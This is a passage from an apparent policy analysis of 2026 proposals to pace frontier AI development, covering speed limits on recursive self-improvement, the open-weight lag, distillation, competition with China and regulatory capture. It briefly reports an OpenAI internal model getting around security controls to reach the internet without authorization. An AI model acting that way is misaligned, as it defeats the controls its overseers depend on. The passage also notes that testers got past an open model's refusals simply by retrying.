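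The power to block would mainly reduce what a company can earn by rushing alone. Assigned evaluators would make it more likely that someone notices the rushing. But in June Amodei was still writing about deployment, so a developer could have kept training a blocked model and using it internally. He acknowledged that stronger rules might become necessary if AI began to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft.

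### The five principles of November

In his essay of November 30, Amodei (2026) extended the proposal to models that companies have not released. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, sets out the five principles in detail. Each would change a different part of the choice between speed and safety:

| Principle | What the law would require | Incentive it would change |
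|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Each company's confidence that its rivals are careful, even with unreleased models |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and training runs | The earnings of a company that rushes alone |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | The chance of catching a careless company |
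| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help improve the next one | The advantage of automating research before rivals do |
| Pacing | No training or release above set capability levels without matching safety | The reward for solving safety problems first |

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement. Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day, and either model would double the pace of research. One developer starts using its model at once, while the other spends 75 days checking it. After those 75 days, the first has gained an extra 75 days of progress at the old pace. That is a substantial lead because the leading American companies are so close together. If the law makes both wait, the careful developer does not fall behind. Companies could still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, as they can under Anthropic's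 own version, according to Parekh.

The Straits Times sees the gap between Anthropic's own 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with one another. Anthropic's behavior also roughly fits that of a company in an assurance problem, which would accept a small burden alone but ask for a law before accepting a large one, though a company could do the same for show.

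Amodei considered two ways to pace AI development. The government could cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or it could stop models that reach certain abilities without adequate safeguards. He is open to both but more "enthusiastic" about the second because it rewards companies for making models safer, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Under capability thresholds, the developer that solves a safety problem first can move ahead first, whereas a cap gives a developer with excellent safeguards no more computing power than a careless one. Thresholds would in effect create by law the race to the top that Amodei hopes market forces will produce.

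But someone would have to decide whether each model's safeguards are good enough for its abilities, and developers would lobby hard over each decision. Amodei suggests that Congress could give this job to an existing federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. He also wants a defined administrative process, to prevent the kind of arbitrary and secret decisions that many people saw in June. Parekh calls the combined powers something close to a "license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even if the danger was not imminent.

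Amodei also insists that obeying these rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. If it did, companies would have little reason to do more than the legal minimum. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees and adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are not aligned. But he considers even the standard Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate".

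Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would raise these limits as safeguards improved. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Parekh notes that the essay specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement. The essay could make a careful company more confident about OpenAI's intentions, but it would not change what anyone earns by rushing.

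### A ban, or more self-policing

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's speed limit would only slow recursive self-improvement down.

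The bill would remove the prize for winning the race by banning superintelligence. In the models of Han and colleagues, reciprocity kept firms careful only if they relied mainly on current income. If companies believed the ban would last, it could put them in that position, because they would have no superintelligence to race toward. But a company that expected a later Congress to repeal the ban would still want to be ahead when that happened, and might interpret the list of forbidden traits as narrowly as possible to keep its lead.

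The White House prefers self-policing under its Accord. It says that AI should not be regulated, yet it shapes the industry by intervening at particular companies, which Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". Self-policing can increase trust between developers if they see the results of one another's checks. But it does little to reduce the earnings of a developer that rushes alone, except through the threat of another intervention.

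### Whether federal law should override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI without passing federal rules to replace the states' own. The attempt failed, and Trump later signed an order intended to curtail state AI laws. Supporters of overriding the states argue that a national industry should not have to follow dozens of different sets of rules. A single national standard could also help developers predict what their rivals will do.

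For frontier safety, however, the existing laws differ less than this argument suggests. California and New York both place most duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and both require a published framework and incident reports. A company that meets New York's stricter reporting deadline also meets California's ordinary one. Developers based elsewhere must obey these laws to do business in those states, so the laws already work as a shared rule for the largest American companies. Overriding them without a replacement would remove that rule.

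In June Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework, and only on the specific safety functions that law covered. States would stay free to regulate matters such as child safety. By November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz, by contrast, could accept federal control of everyday issues such as deepfakes and child safety, but wants states to stay free to regulate frontier models.

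A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, suits the problem of racing better than a ceiling, which prohibits them. Congress legislates slowly, so a ceiling set in 2027 could still apply to models several generations later, and no state could respond to a danger that Congress had not foreseen. A floor gives each developer the same assurance about its rivals as a ceiling would, and a state that demands more of all developers does not weaken that assurance.

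Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the session that starts in January 2027. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch law. After such bargaining, the final bill is unlikely to include an agency with power to stop training runs unless the president changes his mind. Requirements for testing and incident reports have a better chance, since his own task force has already told companies to report rogue behavior.

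## Firms outside the rules and rules that protect incumbents

When a rule slows only some competitors, the rest gain on them. An American law could bind every developer that does business in the United States, but it could not stop a laboratory in Beijing from training a model. A voluntary code does not bind even American developers if they decline to sign it. Amazon did not sign the White House Accord, and on December 1, 2026 it released the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model.

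### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leading developers are L months ahead of an outsider and both advance at the same pace. If the leaders then slow to a fraction k of that pace and the outsider does not, the outsider gains 1 − k months of progress on them each month and catches up after L/(1 − k) months.

| Outsider's lag | Leaders stop (k = 0) | Half pace (k = 0.5) | 80% of the old pace (k = 0.8) |
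|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |

A gentle slowdown makes the lead last longer than a sharp one but doesn't gain more time in total. If leaders with a six-month lead slow to half pace, they make six months of progress in the 12 months before the outsider catches up. At 80% of full pace, they make 24 months of progress in 30. Either way, they end up behind their old schedule by six months, the length of their original lead, and the outsider sets the pace from then on.

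The leaders could also return to full speed before their lead runs out. If they wanted to keep two months of a six-month lead, they could work at half pace for eight months. But they would have to know how big the lead was. If it was really three months, the outsider would pass them after six months, two months before they planned to speed up.

### How far behind the outsiders are

Most estimates of the lag use open-weight models, because anyone can test them and the best ones are Chinese. China's closed models don't seem to be much better. Alibaba offered its Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service. In the spring of 2026, it scored slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6 in data from the research group Epoch AI.

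Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the date when a public closed model first reached it. Epoch AI averages the gap on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two other estimates concern hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute gives one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the other comes from Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*.

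| What the test covers | Source | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months (6 for the best American one) |
| General ability | Epoch AI | First half of 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks | AISI | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
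| Hacking index | Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from the length of the tasks. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open models may be worse at sustained planning, though AISI treats the attack result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer simulations of this kind.

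The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. Two closed models made unusually large gains in hacking in April 2026, and the October estimate came out before the weights of a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even when nobody releases anything, the lag grows by a day each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The estimate depends on the choice of test too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is "a product of a particular era". An old test that both models can nearly complete will hide the gap between them.

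These figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real American lead could be longer. If the leaders slowed to half pace, an outsider would catch up after six to 14 months, based on the range in the table.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's average rose from three months in late 2025 to four in 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Mozilla calculates that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, even without a slowdown. But Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and trends like these seldom hold for long.

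### When outsiders copy the leaders

The catch-up formula assumes that the outsider's pace does not depend on the leaders'. But some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). Suppose a share d of the outsider's progress comes from copying, and this part slows as much as the leaders do. The outsider then catches up after L/((1 − d)(1 − k)) months. If the leaders slow to half pace, a six-month lead lasts 24 months instead of 12 when half the outsider's progress is copied, and the outsider never catches up when all of it is.

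Nobody has a good estimate of d. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic also credits smuggled chips and Chinese companies' use of American computing power through data centers abroad, according to The Decoder.

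METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. An outsider that was three months behind at that point and kept to the old pace would have been about seven months behind a year later, but general estimates of the lag are still three or four months. This suggests that the outsiders have sped up too, though the comparison is rough because it combines different tests and relies on one company's pace. An American slowdown would slow the outsiders down if they sped up by copying, but mostly wouldn't if their own models are now helping with their research.

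Theft would be worse than distillation, since a developer that stole the newest model's weights could erase the American lead immediately. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the lead "functionally illusory" for this reason and argues that companies should slow down and use the extra time to improve their security. Anthropic said one purpose of its six-week training delay was to protect its weights. Spending a month on security may therefore preserve more of the lead than using it to build a better model.

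### The China objection

Berkowitz reports that David Sacks and other technology investors and commentators argued, on the day Amodei's September essay came out, that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Leavy (2026) made the same objection a few days later in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Amodei accepts the premise and writes in the essay that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Anthropic has described the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI as "among the greatest threats to a successful transition". Sacks and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how much of the lead is worth giving up.

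Amodei also replies that slowing from extremely fast progress to only somewhat fast progress would sacrifice little. This is convincing for the benefits of AI, most of which would arrive slightly later. Whether it holds for competition with China depends on how fast Chinese developers are moving. If American developers gave up the speed they have gained from automating research, they would return to roughly their 2025 pace. A Chinese developer still working at that pace would not gain on them, but one that had sped up on its own would.

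Parrack, of the research group Forethought, has a better answer. The essay puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar gap, with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models. On those figures, the American company could slow to 53% of its full pace and still match a Chinese rival that had caught up and had nothing left to copy.

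Parrack adds that slowing down may delay a firm less than it seems to, because hurrying causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release.

The American advantage in chips would shrink if China pooled its computing power and the United States did not. If the United States had nine times China's computing power, split equally among five developers, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. The advantage also depends on export controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that these controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips sooner, so controls that help for a few years could do harm after ten.

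Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips and accepts somewhat weaker models until then. A slowdown of a few months looks less risky if China is not trying to overtake anyone soon, as this suggests it may not be. A long slowdown is still risky, since a close follower is well placed to overtake a leader that stops. Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible, and considers an indefinite pause impractical for anyone who accepts this.

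### What the United States and China have agreed

A parallel slowdown in China would remove most of the objection, but the two governments have agreed on much less, and none of it limits how fast developers in either country may train models. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. When President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but this did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

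### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models create a problem that would remain even if American companies kept their lead. The developer of a closed model can ban criminals it finds misusing the model, or withdraw the model altogether, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. AISI's testers met few refusals from one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and got past them by trying again.

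These models are already useful for hacking. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. A leading developer that withholds a dangerous ability therefore gives defenders of computer systems a few months before an open model has it too. AISI regards this interval as time to prepare, and it would shrink if the leading developers slowed down and the open developers did not.

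A government could respond by banning open-weight models above a certain level of ability. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have helped the leading closed developers commercially. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model scored three index points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins. A ban could therefore have a good safety argument behind it and also remove those companies' cheapest competitors.

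### Rules that protect incumbents

Regulatory capture can happen even when everyone is honest about safety. Suppose evaluators, auditors and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $50 million a year.

Leading firms can also gain by writing the standards. If a rule requires what they already do, they don't have to change anything, while their rivals must catch up. Karpf (2026) makes this complaint about Amodei's three-step plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but finds that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which already carries out the tests and audits it wants governments to require of everyone.

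Karpf expects embedded evaluators to be captured too, through their pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. The essay also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. These objections are a strong argument for having the state appoint and pay evaluators, but a weaker one against having evaluators at all, since METR has already published findings that Anthropic must have disliked.

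Companies may also make promises to head off a law. As Berkowitz points out, the timing in September 2026 was suspicious. Members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep them in session to act on AI, and putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms". Six of the companies signed the White House Accord, which has no penalties, 17 days after Amodei's essay. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also asking for legislation, and Vice President JD Vance complained about such requests, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Asking for a law makes little sense as a way to prevent regulation, unless a company hopes for a weak law in place of a strong one.

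Sacks's two objections are also hard to reconcile. A slowdown that gave China the lead would be a poor way for American companies to protect their position. Both objections could hold only if the rules hurt the leading American companies against foreign developers but helped them against small American ones.

### What safety rules did to entry in other industries

Drug regulation provides the best evidence that safety rules can protect large firms. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 42 a year to about 16 after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The law was probably not the only cause, because drug development also became less productive in Britain over the same period, though the decline was smaller. In 1990 Lacy Glenn Thomas compared companies of different sizes and found that the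 stricter rules badly hurt small firms' research, while the largest firms gained enough from the loss of competitors to offset their own higher costs.

A European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had a similar effect on software. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. The law deals with privacy rather than safety, and some of those apps may have had little value. Still, most of its duties applied to small developers as well as large ones, and many of the small ones evidently decided that complying was not worth the cost.

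Until 1978 a US federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and in 40 years it admitted no new major carriers. Congress then abolished the controls on routes and fares but kept the FAA's safety rules. Dozens of new airlines started flying within a few years. Many later failed, but having to get a safety certificate had not kept them out.

New frontier AI models, like new drugs, need expensive tests, but the tests are a much smaller share of the total cost. For a company that spends $1 billion on computing power to train its models, the $20 million in the earlier example would add 2%. Safety rules are therefore unlikely to be what keeps new firms away from the frontier, though they could easily burden smaller developers that are far from it.

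### Limiting capture

Laws usually protect small developers with thresholds, like the revenue and computing limits in the American and European laws. But these can also exempt the outside competitors that worry the leading firms. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both the European and the Californian limits. The model scored 148 on Epoch's index in early 2026, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier and probably trained with about ten times as much computation. The European Commission can partly address this by designating a model below its limit as a systemic risk. Revenue thresholds can also miss such competitors, because a company that gives its models away may earn very little from them. Thresholds based on what a model can do would catch these cases, but someone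 would have to test a model to find out whether the rule applies to it.

Public rule-making makes capture harder to hide. An American agency normally has to publish a draft rule, accept comments from anyone and give reasons that a court can review. A small developer could then object to a requirement that only Anthropic could meet, which it cannot do when six companies set their standards in private. The process still favors organizations that can afford to take part. In a 2006 study of 40 federal rules, Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies tended to change their drafts in the direction businesses wanted.

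When a leading company asks for a rule that would bind it, it helps to check which companies the rule would burden most. Compulsory embedded evaluators would be little burden to Anthropic, which already has them. The legal speed limit that Amodei proposed in November would instead fall most heavily on whichever company was ahead, so his critics cannot easily explain it as an attempt to hold back smaller rivals. Karpf wrote two months before that proposal.

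Karpf would rather not depend on rules that the companies have designed. The essay cites former FTC chair Lina Khan, who argues that the agency could do much more with its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. This approach needs no new standard that the leading companies could write. But the FTC usually acts after customers have been harmed, so it would do little about a dangerous model not yet on sale.
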